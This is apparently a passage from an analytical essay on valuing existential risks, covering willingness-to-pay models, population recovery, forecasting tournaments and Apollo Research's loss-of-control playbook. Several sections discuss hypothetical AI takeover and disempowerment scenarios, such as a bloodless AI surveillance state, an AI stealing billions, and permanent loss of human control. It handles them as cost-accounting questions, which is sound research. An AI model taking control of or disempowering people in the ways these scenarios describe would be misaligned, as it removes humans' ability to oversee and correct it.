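Their estimates depend heavily on the two parameters. Cutting *k* from 7 to 3 roughly halves the willingness to pay to avert pandemics. The 2017 paper shows the effect of both parameters, for a pandemic that also arrives every 50 years but kills about 5 percent on average:

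| VSL multiple | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 13% | 5% |
| k = 7 | 27% | 10% |
| k = 10 | 34% | 14% |

Most of the difference between the two columns comes from discounting. If consumption keeps growing, future people are richer, and a higher η makes their losses count for less today. Here it raises the effective discount rate on future consumption from 2 to 6 percent a year. Discounting, like the length of the horizon, doesn't affect a comparison between extinction and a permanent lock-in of constant severity that begins on the same day, because it shrinks both losses by the same proportion.

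Willingness to pay also isn't additive across threats. In the 2017 paper's base case at η = 2, society would pay 15 percent to avert nuclear terrorism, which the paper treats as purely economic damage, and 27 percent to avert the pandemic, but only 36 percent to avert both. Adding separate valuations of existential risks will therefore overstate the total.

Even the low estimates far exceed actual spending. With *k* at 2 or 3, Martin and Pindyck estimate the willingness to pay to avert pandemics at 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was about $8 billion that year.

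### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from people's decisions about small risks, such as whether to take a more dangerous job for higher pay. Martin and Pindyck argue that they can use it because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. This argument doesn't apply to extinction, where each person's chance of dying is 100 percent.

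Martin and Pindyck expect people to value escape from certain death at more than the value of a statistical life (VSL). But a study they cite, by Hugonnier and colleagues, found a VSL of $8.4 million and a willingness to pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, presumably because people can't pay more than they have. At k = 7, the lives of all Americans are together valued at about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of US economic output over the next 40 years. They accept that this overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake.

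Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies the same tool to extinction by considering a low probability of it. At about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The calculation covers only death, so it doesn't provide a weight for a takeover that people survive.

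### Severity expressed in money

Economists often use a permanent consumption equivalent as a severity weight for a complicated loss. It is the percentage cut in consumption, the same every year, that would do as much harm as the loss. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) report their results this way in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They add an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and calculate the harm from the extra warming that AI causes. With weak climate policy, and allowing for AI's help in adapting to climate change, the loss is equivalent to 1.59 percent of consumption if AI affects growth as earlier information technology did, and 23.24 percent if it starts a new industrial revolution.

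The 23 percent is easy to misread because it is measured against consumption in a world without AI. In the same units, AI's benefits in the industrial-revolution case are worth 87 percent, so the loss is about 12 percent of consumption in the richer world that people would otherwise have had. With the curvature that Ye and colleagues use (η = 1.35) and a *k* of 7, that is a severity of only 0.02. Under one alternative discount rate, their climate loss reaches 418 percent of consumption, which is possible only because it is measured against a much poorer world than the one where the damage occurs.

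This kind of accounting captures little of the loss from deaths. Ye and colleagues count health damages as 0.55 percent of GDP at 3°C of warming and take future population from fixed projections. Heat deaths therefore reduce output in their model, but not the number of people whose welfare it adds up.

### What the money measure misses in a lock-in

If utility depends only on consumption, disempowerment counts as a loss only when it also makes people poorer. A permanent dictatorship under which incomes kept growing at the normal rate would have a severity of 0. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which models how investors might price AI companies, gives an example of a loss that would count. In its main example, AI raises total consumption by half, but a displaced household keeps only half its former share, so its consumption falls by 25 percent. At the paper's risk aversion of 4, and with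 k = 7, the severity is 0.065. If the household kept two thirds of its former share, its consumption would not fall and the severity would be 0, however little say it had in running the economy.

A modeller can get around this by asking people what fraction of their consumption they would give up permanently to avoid a lock-in, since the answer could include the value they place on freedom. The modeller would still need to convert that fraction into a severity weight. If people would give up 30 percent, and k = 7, the severity is 0.06 at η = 2 and 0.09 at η = 4. In the earlier example of 8 billion people over 100 years, the loss is 49 billion or 73 billion person-years, whereas someone who used the 30 percent directly as the severity weight would report 240 billion. A severity of 0.3 is equivalent to losing 68 percent of one's consumption at η = 2, or 48 percent at η = 4.

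Long lock-ins also raise a problem with the zero level. Martin and Pindyck assume that the VSL stays at the same multiple of wealth however rich people become, so the level of consumption that is as bad as death rises with economic growth. They interpret the utility of the dead as the social value of the assets that pass to heirs or others, but extinction leaves no one to receive them.

Suppose a lock-in freezes consumption at today's level, when it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year. Without the lock-in, people would be 7.4 times richer after a century. With k = 7, the severity in that year is 0.91 at η = 2 and 3.8 at η = 3. At η = 3, severity passes 1 after 68 years, and from then on living at today's standard counts as worse than being dead in the model, though few people alive today would agree.

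In work on health spending that Martin and Pindyck discuss, Robert Hall and Charles Jones add a constant to the utility function, which keeps the zero level at a fixed amount of consumption. If the constant is set to match the same VSL today, the severity after a century of stagnation is 0.11 at η = 2 and 0.07 at η = 3. So two models with the same value of a life today can give severities for the same lock-in that differ by a factor of more than fifty.

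Those results are more believable, but the evidence on how the VSL changes with income supports neither version. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the VSL rises by 0.5 to 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent. In their own model it rises by 1 percent, and with the fixed constant it rises by more than 2 percent at η = 2.

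## Alexandrie and Eden: whether a smaller population recovers

In Martin and Pindyck's model, a population that loses 5% of its members never returns to its old path. Many arguments for prioritizing extinction risk assume instead that survivors eventually rebuild their numbers. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) checked that assumption against three standard population models and found that only one clearly supports it. Their paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

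### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which the reference article *Derek Parfit* lists as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. But he thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because Earth could stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the generations that might have lived in that time.

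He was right about most people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of the comparison on British adults, with 80 percent killed instead of 99. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent thought the difference between 80 and 100 percent killed was the bigger one. That rose to 50 percent among participants asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those given a description of a very long and happy future. But both groups were also told that humanity could recover, or had recovered, from the catastrophe with survivors, so their answers can't show whether people believe it would.

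Parfit's ranking depends on whether the population recovers. Let *ℓ* be the fraction of all present and future person-years that the 99 percent war destroys. The gap between peace and that war is *ℓ*, and the gap between that war and extinction is 1 − *ℓ*, so Parfit is right that the second gap is larger if *ℓ* is below one half. If the survivors rebuild within a few centuries and humanity lasts a million years, *ℓ* is close to 0 and the second gap is far larger. If the population stays 99 percent below its path forever, *ℓ* is 0.99, and extinction would destroy only the remaining 1 percent of person-years.

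### The long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden write for philanthropists who give every generation equal weight. They consider only actions that matter mainly through how many people live, and they grant both a form of the total view and the claim that most lives will probably be in the far future. They question whether it follows that money spent on preventing extinction does the most good. This follows only if any change in population short of extinction is temporary, an assumption they call Recovery, and if saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population.

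To compare risks, they imagine governments that care only about people now alive. Spending *m* on averting catastrophe *i* leaves it with probability C(m), and each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before. Let U be the number of current lives that remain after the catastrophe, as a fraction of the number without it. A government that divides its budget well will keep shifting money between risks until the last dollar does equal good everywhere:

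−C′(m) × (1 − U) = λ, for every catastrophe

Here −C′(m) is the fall in probability that the last dollar buys, and λ is the benefit that all the risks end up sharing. A philanthropist with a small budget values the same dollar by its effect on W, the fraction of all current and future lives that remain. The benefit is −C′(m) × (1 − W), and substituting from the first equation gives

benefit = λ × (1 − W) / (1 − U)

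The fraction at the end, the long-term value ratio, is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction it is 100/100, or 1. If a catastrophe kills 10 percent of people and makes the future 2 percent smaller, the ratio is 0.2, and a dollar spent on preventing it does a fifth as much long-run good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction. If the future is 10 percent smaller, the ratio is 1 and the two dollars do equal long-run good.

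That last result holds because governments in this model have already worked harder on the worse threat. Extinction is ten times as bad as a permanent loss of 10 percent, but the last dollar spent on preventing it lowers its probability by only a tenth as much. The ratio ranks uses of money, whereas Parfit was ranking outcomes, and the two rankings can differ. If a catastrophe kills 99 percent of people and destroys 80 percent of the future, its ratio is 0.81, so preventing extinction is the better use of money. Yet the gap between peace and this catastrophe, which Parfit thought was the smaller one, is larger than the gap between this catastrophe and extinction.

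### Three models of what survivors do

If half the population vanished but every farm and factory survived, each worker would have twice as much capital. With capital earning a third of all income, as Alexandrie and Eden assume, wages would rise by about 26 percent. Living standards apparently did rise for ordinary people after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much. Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors choose to have now that they are richer.

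In the social determinants model, norms about family size set the birth rate, and wages don't affect it. A population that loses half its members stays at half the size it would have been, at least until the norms change, so the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

The Malthusian model is the one that gives Recovery. In it, a fixed supply of natural resources limits the population. When some people die, the survivors each have more land and income, so they have more children until the population returns to the limit. The loss is temporary, and the ratio is below 1.

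The Barro-Becker model, which economists widely use to study modern birth rates, has no fixed resource limit. A parent's utility in it is

u = c^σ + α × n^(1−ε) × u′

where *c* is the parent's consumption, *n* is the number of children, u′ is each child's utility and *α* sets how much parents care about their children. The exponents make each further unit of consumption, and each further child, add less. With no technological progress, raising a child costs a + b × w, where *a* is the cost in goods, *w* is the wage and *b* is the fraction of working time the child takes up (0.16 in Alexandrie and Eden's version).

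Higher wages therefore let parents afford more children, but each child also costs them more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the first effect is stronger after small catastrophes, and the population partly recovers. When a catastrophe kills more than about 13 percent of people, the second effect is stronger, and the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of eventual to initial loss is highest when about 35 percent die.

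The ratio can't stay high for much larger catastrophes, because the most that can be lost is the whole future. If 99 percent of people die, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Alexandrie and Eden are cautious about the calibration and conclude from it only that some risks could have a ratio above 1.

### Catastrophes that also destroy capital

Their firmer result doesn't depend on calibration. A nuclear war that kills half the population may also destroy half the factories and buildings. Under constant returns to scale, half the workers using half the capital produce half the output, so wages and income per person don't change. Survivors then have no economic reason to change the number of children they have, and the population stays 50 percent lower.

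The Malthusian model is an exception if the war spares natural resources. In a post in *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Alexandrie says that even there the population doesn't recover if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion. (The post also puts the ratio above 1 when there is recovery, which reverses the paper's equation.)

| Model | Ratio if only people die | Ratio if capital falls in the same proportion |
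|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | Below 1 | Below 1, or 1 if natural resources fall too |
| Barro-Becker | Below 1 for losses under about 13%, above 1 for larger ones | 1 |
| Extinction, in any model | 1 | 1 |

Two catastrophes with the same death toll can cause very different long-run welfare losses, because a pandemic leaves capital largely intact while a war or an asteroid does not. Parfit's example was a nuclear war, so the Barro-Becker version of his case looks more like the right-hand column.

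Alexandrie and Eden use a deliberately odd intervention to show how much depends on whether a population increase is permanent. A donor saves a life with malaria nets for about $5,000 and also adds $40,000 of capital, the world average per person, so that the extra person doesn't dilute everyone else's share. At $45,000 per life, $100 saves 0.0022 lives. If the population stays proportionally larger for ever, and there are 8 billion people now and 10²⁴ expected future lives, that $100 adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who made the estimate of future lives, put the return on $100 of biosecurity spending at 2 × 10⁸ lives.

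If the population instead returned to its old path within a century, the same $100 would add at most 0.22 person-years. Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking their figure literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

### What extinction's special status requires

Preventing extinction is the best use of money in this framework only if every other catastrophe would destroy a smaller fraction of the future than of the present population. Partial recovery is enough to meet this condition. Parfit's ranking requires a fuller recovery, in which survivors of the 99 percent war keep over half of the future that humanity would otherwise have had.

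Even full recovery isn't quite sufficient. In the Malthusian model, a permanent increase in natural resources permanently increases the population, so protecting farmland from permanent ruin can have a ratio of 1 without saving anyone's life.

The obvious objection is that the Malthusian model may be right in the long run, even though it describes the present badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. Families with an inherited tendency to have more children could come to make up most of the population, or machine labour could grow until it runs into limits on energy or land. Alexandrie and Eden accept both possibilities, and concede in a footnote that such crowded futures might contain most of the expected value even if they are unlikely. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for their case. They reply that resource-increasing interventions might then compete with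 preventing extinction, but this does not refute Recovery.

Evidence on birth rates gives reason to doubt that a smaller population would recover. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) finds no case of a low-fertility population returning to a sustained rate high enough to stop its decline. It cites a forecast with a 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. However, these populations reached low fertility gradually, and survivors of a disaster might behave differently.

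Low fertility also reduces the number of future lives at stake. If the whole world settled at the recent US rate of 1.66 children per woman, Geruso and Spears calculate that fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. A permanent 10 percent loss would remove the same share of that smaller future, but far fewer lives. They worry that a small enough population could not sustain a complex economy or survive a further shock. With replacement at about 2.05, each generation would be 81 percent as large as the last, so losing 10 percent of people would make the population reach any such dangerous size about half a generation sooner.

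The ratio also depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that governments already divide their spending sensibly among risks. If they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, a dollar spent on preventing extinction does more good than the ratio implies. Alexandrie and Eden offer the malaria-net calculation partly as a reply, because it uses estimated costs instead of assumptions about governments. The second assumption is that each catastrophe has its own budget. A better vaccine programme reduces the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together, so the ratio for such a programme would be an average across all of them.

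### The same tenth over 10,000 years

In a simple example, a population would have stayed at 8 billion for 10,000 years, but 10 percent of people die at the start. Each person-year is worth 1, and the baseline without the deaths is 80 trillion person-years.

If the population never returns to the path it would have followed, 800 million people are missing in each of the 10,000 years, and the loss is 800 million × 10,000 = 8 trillion person-years. If it recovers in a straight line over 100 years, an average of 400 million people are missing during that century, and the loss is 400 million × 100 = 40 billion person-years. Ord pictures a loss as the area between two curves. On that picture, the permanent loss is a long rectangle and the temporary loss is a small triangle at its left-hand end.

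| What happens | Person-years lost | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% die, no recovery | 8 trillion | 10% |
| 10% die, linear recovery over 1,000 years | 400 billion | 0.5% |
| 10% die, linear recovery over 100 years | 40 billion | 0.05% |
| Nobody dies, lock-in with severity 0.1 throughout | 8 trillion | 10% |

The first three rows have the same death toll, but their welfare losses vary by a factor of 200. With linear recovery, the share lost is *f* × *T* / (2 × *H*), where *T* is the recovery time and *H* is the horizon. A longer horizon therefore reduces the share lost to a temporary decline, while the share lost to a permanent one stays at *f*. Modellers can't calculate the welfare loss from the share of people who die without also specifying a recovery path, which a forecast that 10 percent of humanity will die doesn't include.

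The lock-in matches only the row without recovery. (A later section discusses how long a locked-in state would really last.) A modeller who enters it as "10 percent of the population lost" in a model with a 100-year recovery treats a permanent harm as temporary and understates it by a factor of 200. Raising *f* can't correct this, because even if almost everyone died, recovery within a century would limit the loss to 0.5 percent of the baseline. To match the lock-in, *f* would have to be 2,000 percent.

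The Barro-Becker model would introduce a different distortion. If a lock-in with severity 0.3 were entered as the death of 30 percent of people, the model would predict higher wages, fewer births and a long-run loss of more than 30 percent, all because of deaths that never happened. Entering the lock-in with no deaths doesn't work either, because Alexandrie and Eden's framework leaves out quality of life. The short-run and long-run losses would both be zero, making the long-term value ratio 0/0. The severity weight has to multiply the welfare of living people in each year of the lock-in, outside the equations that determine population size.

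## Forecasts and damage estimates that count deaths or dollars

Alexandrie and Eden compare how much long-run harm different catastrophes do, but anyone dividing a budget also needs to know how likely each one is. Researchers usually get those probabilities by asking people, and the question has to define the catastrophe precisely so that everyone forecasts the same event. Most definitions use a number of deaths or a sum of money. These are fairly easy to check afterwards, but they don't fit a catastrophe in which people survive and the economy keeps running.

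### The tournament's two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the researchers split existential catastrophe into two types. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, and Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* points out that some people could therefore survive it.

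With 8 billion people alive, the first threshold is 800 million deaths. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything in recorded history would reach it. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The second threshold also has the odd result that humanity would count as extinct if an AI kept only a thousand people alive forever in a space station. Permanent AI rule over all 8 billion people, with no one killed, would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe.

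According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. These disagreements are large, but both groups were estimating the probability of the same events, which is the best argument for counting deaths. If the question had been about "disempowerment", some of the gap might have come from people defining the word differently.

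### From a forecast to a sum worth paying

A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, converts the superforecasters' medians into money ("XPT" is the tournament). Take their 3.85 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050:

1. The post assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent of people. With 9.7 billion alive in 2050, the expected death toll is 0.0385 × 0.1 × 9.7 billion, or about 37 million.
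2. About 1.44 million of these expected deaths would be in the United States.
3. Reducing the risk by 1 percent of its size, from 3.85 to about 3.81 percent, would avert some 14,400 American deaths. At $7 million each, a low official figure for the value of a statistical life, this is worth $101 billion.
4. The post assumes that all the deaths come at the end of the period, 28 years after the tournament. Discounting at 3 percent a year brings the value down to $44 billion.

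| Risk by 2050 | Probability | Expected deaths worldwide | Value to the US of a 1 percent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 1.83% | 17.8 million | $21.0 billion |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.73% | 7.1 million | $8.4 billion |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 3.85% | 37.4 million | $44.2 billion |
| Extinction from AI | 0.03% | 2.9 million | $3.4 billion |
| Extinction from any cause | 0.3% | 29.1 million | $34.5 billion |

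The post's author warns that nobody has checked the workings, although the figures in the table do follow from the forecasts. The author also describes the catastrophe figures as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could kill far more than 10 percent of people. For 2100, the post's estimates are 103.5 million expected deaths from extinction but only 93.7 million from catastrophes of every size, even though nearly every extinction would also be a catastrophe. If the 1 percent chance of extinction is part of the 9.05 percent chance of catastrophe, the total for catastrophes should be 103.5 million plus 83.3 million from the smaller ones, or about 187 million. That is about twice the post's figure, and it still assumes that every smaller catastrophe kills only 10 percent.

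The method comes from Shulman and Thornley, who use it to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over that decade, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. Americans alive today would receive about 79 percent of this benefit, or $510 billion, which is more than the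 programme would cost.

Shulman and Thornley defend cost-benefit analysis partly on political grounds. They argue that voters would reject a government that imposed extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in existential risk, whereas American regulators already use cost-benefit analysis. They also think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy with those extreme costs, because the most effective measures save enough present lives to pass a cost-benefit test. The weak point is their estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which they support with a thought experiment rather than data. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

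Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the background risk also mixes deaths with outcomes that people survive. They combine Ord's figures for the coming century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe. But Ord's 10 percent is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which by his definition includes dystopias that people survive. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, so any bloodless takeover among Ord's AI scenarios would be counted as though five ninths of humanity had died. This doesn't affect their cost-benefit result, which depends on a separate assumption that the risk can be reduced by 0.1 percentage points. But it makes their claim that the average American has a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe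 within a decade less well supported.

### Why a bloodless lock-in scores zero

Using the tournament's own forecasts causes the opposite error, an underestimate. A lock-in that kills nobody adds no expected deaths, so its estimated damage is zero dollars no matter how highly a government values a life.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of such a lock-in by 2050, and that it would take away 30 percent of everyone's welfare for the rest of their lives. For the people then alive, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.01 × 0.3 × 9.7 billion, or about 29 million deaths. That equals the expected deaths from all extinction risk in the table. At the same rates, cutting the chance of this lock-in by 1 percent would be worth $34.5 billion to the United States. Even if the lock-in took away only 5 percent of welfare, the expected loss would be equivalent to 4.9 million deaths, more than the superforecasters'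 forecast implies for extinction from AI. The 1 percent is invented, but a modeller who uses only the tournament's questions implicitly assumes that the chance of lock-in is zero.

Counting years of life instead of deaths still doesn't measure how good those years are. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that halving all human-made extinction risks for a century would save between 296 billion and 412 billion life-years. It values each one at world output per person, about $13,100. (The paper prints two incompatible dollar totals, so the life-year estimate is more reliable.) A life-year here is one person living for one year, and a year under a permanent dictatorship counts the same as a year of freedom. Multiplying life-years by a severity weight could account for the difference.

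A more recent question from the Forecasting Research Institute also counts harm without deaths. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. A lock-in could count, but only through the damage it caused along the way. The death and dollar thresholds also differ greatly in size, since 50 deaths valued at $7 million each come to $350 million. Because the question covers everything from a deadly industrial accident to extinction, the answers give little idea of the expected loss.

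Shulman and Thornley's method could count a lock-in that kills no one. They think cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments as well as to protect themselves. Their main example is a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Citizens might also pay to keep their descendants free, although converting that sum into a severity weight would raise the difficulties already discussed for Martin and Pindyck's model.

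### Surveys that join extinction to disempowerment

Some surveys avoid giving disempowerment a score of zero by asking about it together with extinction. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them answered 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the question's framing.

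The combined question includes bloodless takeovers, but the answers are harder to use. Each respondent has to decide which takeovers are "similarly" severe, and someone who reads that as "about as bad as extinction" will leave out the milder ones. The modeller also can't tell how much of the resulting probability is extinction and how much is lock-in. A 5 percent answer implies an expected loss of 5 percent of baseline welfare if it is all extinction, but only 1.5 percent if it is all lock-in at a severity of 0.3.

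People seem to disagree about which outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) count as "doom". An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked readers to choose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options ranged from a catastrophe of mass suffering to a world where everybody is much better off but inequality has grown. In one option between these, an AI takes control without bloodshed, sets up a surveillance state and stops humans from settling space, while human welfare otherwise rises rapidly. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

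In the same poll, the median probability was 15 percent for a catastrophe with mass deaths and also 15 percent for disempowerment without them. Someone who held both medians could report a 15 or 30 percent chance of doom, depending only on whether they counted disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, and the disempowerment figure is based on five to seven answers. The poll shows that "doom" is ambiguous, but it can't be used to infer what AI researchers think.

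The poll's author disagreed with the majority and considered even a gentle takeover doom if it blocked settlement of the universe, because it would destroy so much of the long-term future's value. A reader who compares the same outcome with life today could call it an improvement.

A commenter raised a different objection, that the options in the middle of the list would never last, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. If that is right, counting deaths is a better method than it looks, since most takeovers would eventually cause deaths that could be counted. But those deaths would have to occur before the forecast's end date, and within five years to meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The author replied that keeping humans alive might take a powerful AI very few resources. Anyone who uses deaths to measure takeover risk is siding with the commenter, perhaps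 without having considered the question.

### Apollo Research's two axes

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research measures harm in dollars in its *Loss of Control Playbook*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote it for policymakers, who have laws and codes that mention "loss of control" over AI but no agreed definition of the term. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate their damage in dollars.

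Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and to what degree, so it combines scope and intensity, which Bostrom's grid separates. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the process causing the harm. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

These definitions could describe a lock-in quite well, because a slightly worse world that nobody can ever change would have low severity and very high persistence. But Stix and colleagues measure both by each scenario's economic cost and enter the same figure on both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the plot can't show a mild but permanent loss.

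Stix and colleagues measure severity in dollars because cost estimates are standardised and widely available, and because research on blackouts, pandemics, wars and recessions finds that larger or longer disasters generally cost more. A dollar scale also lets them compare a power cut with a war and use a threshold that officials already know. In 2011, the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, which is about $1.4 billion today. Stix and colleagues call an event below this threshold a "deviation". Events above it are "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost. The most severe category is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

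The position on each axis is 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion), so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Email software makes people more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Pandemic that kills 25 to 35 percent of people | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

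A scale like this is useful for rough sorting, because even a tenfold error changes a scenario's score only a little. Its scores would be badly misleading as severity weights, since the anxiety scenario scores 66 out of 100 but does about 86,000 times less harm than extinction.

### The prices of extinction and anxiety

The figure for extinction is the average of two estimates. The first, from the legal scholar Richard Posner, is $600 trillion and values each life at $50,000. The second is $487 trillion, the world's total wealth in 2025, on the grounds that extinction would destroy all of it.

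At $50,000 per life, Posner's total implies 12 billion lives. Stix and colleagues use the same value for their pandemic but a population of 8 billion, so the estimated damage from killing about 30 percent of people is only 22 percent of the damage from killing everyone. The $50,000 is also very low. At the $7 million per life used in the forum calculation, 8 billion lives are worth $56,000 trillion, about a hundred times the playbook's figure for extinction.

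The anxiety scenario comes from a story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which a popular AI tool for writing emails gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful. Stix and colleagues assume that the tool gives an anxiety disorder to an extra 1 percent of the 274 million adults in the United States. That is 2.74 million people, each with additional medical costs of $2,305 a year, for a total of $6.32 billion a year. This total leaves out the distress and everyone who becomes more anxious without needing treatment.

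Dividing the price of a year of anxiety by the price of a year of life gives an unintended severity weight. If an average person has 40 years left, $50,000 per life is $1,250 per year. A year of anxiety at $2,305 then has a severity of 1.8, which makes it worse than not living. At $7 million per life, a year is worth $175,000 and the severity of anxiety drops to 0.013. The first weight is so high because it divides American medical bills by a very low price for a life anywhere in the world. Giving all 8 billion people an anxiety disorder would cost $18.4 trillion a year, and in under 30 years the total would exceed the price of extinction at $50,000 per life.

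Duration is also a problem elsewhere in the table. For the "decades of economic dislocation", Stix and colleagues take the 15 percent fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression and apply it to a single year's output. This gives the $16.7 trillion, which they acknowledge is extremely conservative. If the same loss lasted 20 years, it would total $334 trillion. The scenario would go from 3 percent as bad as extinction to 61 percent, but its position on the scale would rise by only about 9 points.

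### Disempowerment excluded, then priced as extinction

The playbook excludes human disempowerment in a footnote "due to its uncertain nature". The exclusion is understandable. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a problem that may develop gradually, in which it may be hard to tell when people lost control, and the harm may not yet have caused any damage to estimate in dollars.

Two of the four extinction scenarios in the table still involve disempowerment. One is from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who compares permanently disempowered humans to chimpanzees today. Stix and colleagues count his scenario as extinction and put its damage at $543.5 trillion. This is partly justified, because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment by AI.

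The other scenario is from Carlsmith, and the case for treating it as extinction is weaker. The passage Stix and colleagues quote describes extinction only as "one salient route" to disempowering humans, and his argument, which a later section examines, doesn't require anyone to die. Treating his scenario as extinction gives disempowerment a severity of 1. Leaving disempowerment out, as the footnote says they do, would in practice give it a severity of 0. They don't defend either number, and they admit that extinction may be over-represented among their 12 scenarios because it is so easy to quantify.

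One scenario in the table also shows how a takeover that hurts no one could be given a dollar figure. In it, an AI steals "billions of dollars", and Stix and colleagues count the stolen money, about $3 billion, as damage. By that rule, an AI that took all human property without hurting anyone would do $487 trillion of damage, or 90 percent of the figure for extinction. An economist who treats theft as a transfer would count only what was destroyed in the process, which might be almost nothing. Neither figure depends on how people would live after losing their property.

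Stix and colleagues suggest that, instead of counting dollars, researchers could score the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1 or measure wellbeing directly. The health score would be a severity weight, and the wellbeing measure could supply one, but Stix and colleagues leave both to later work. A health score would miss lost freedom, as the health surveys do. The measured loss of wellbeing would depend on whether researchers compared people's lives with life before the takeover or with the lives they might otherwise have had.

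## Models that value permanent disempowerment as if it were extinction

Stix and colleagues treated two disempowerment scenarios as equivalent to extinction, giving them a severity weight of 1. Several mathematical models of existential risk do the same by construction, because they include only one state after a catastrophe and assign it a value of zero. This simplification is harmless for some purposes but badly misleading for others.

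### The Simple Model

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, borrows what he calls the Simple Model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity gets through is worth *v*. Every century also carries the same probability *r* of an existential catastrophe, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is

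V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent.

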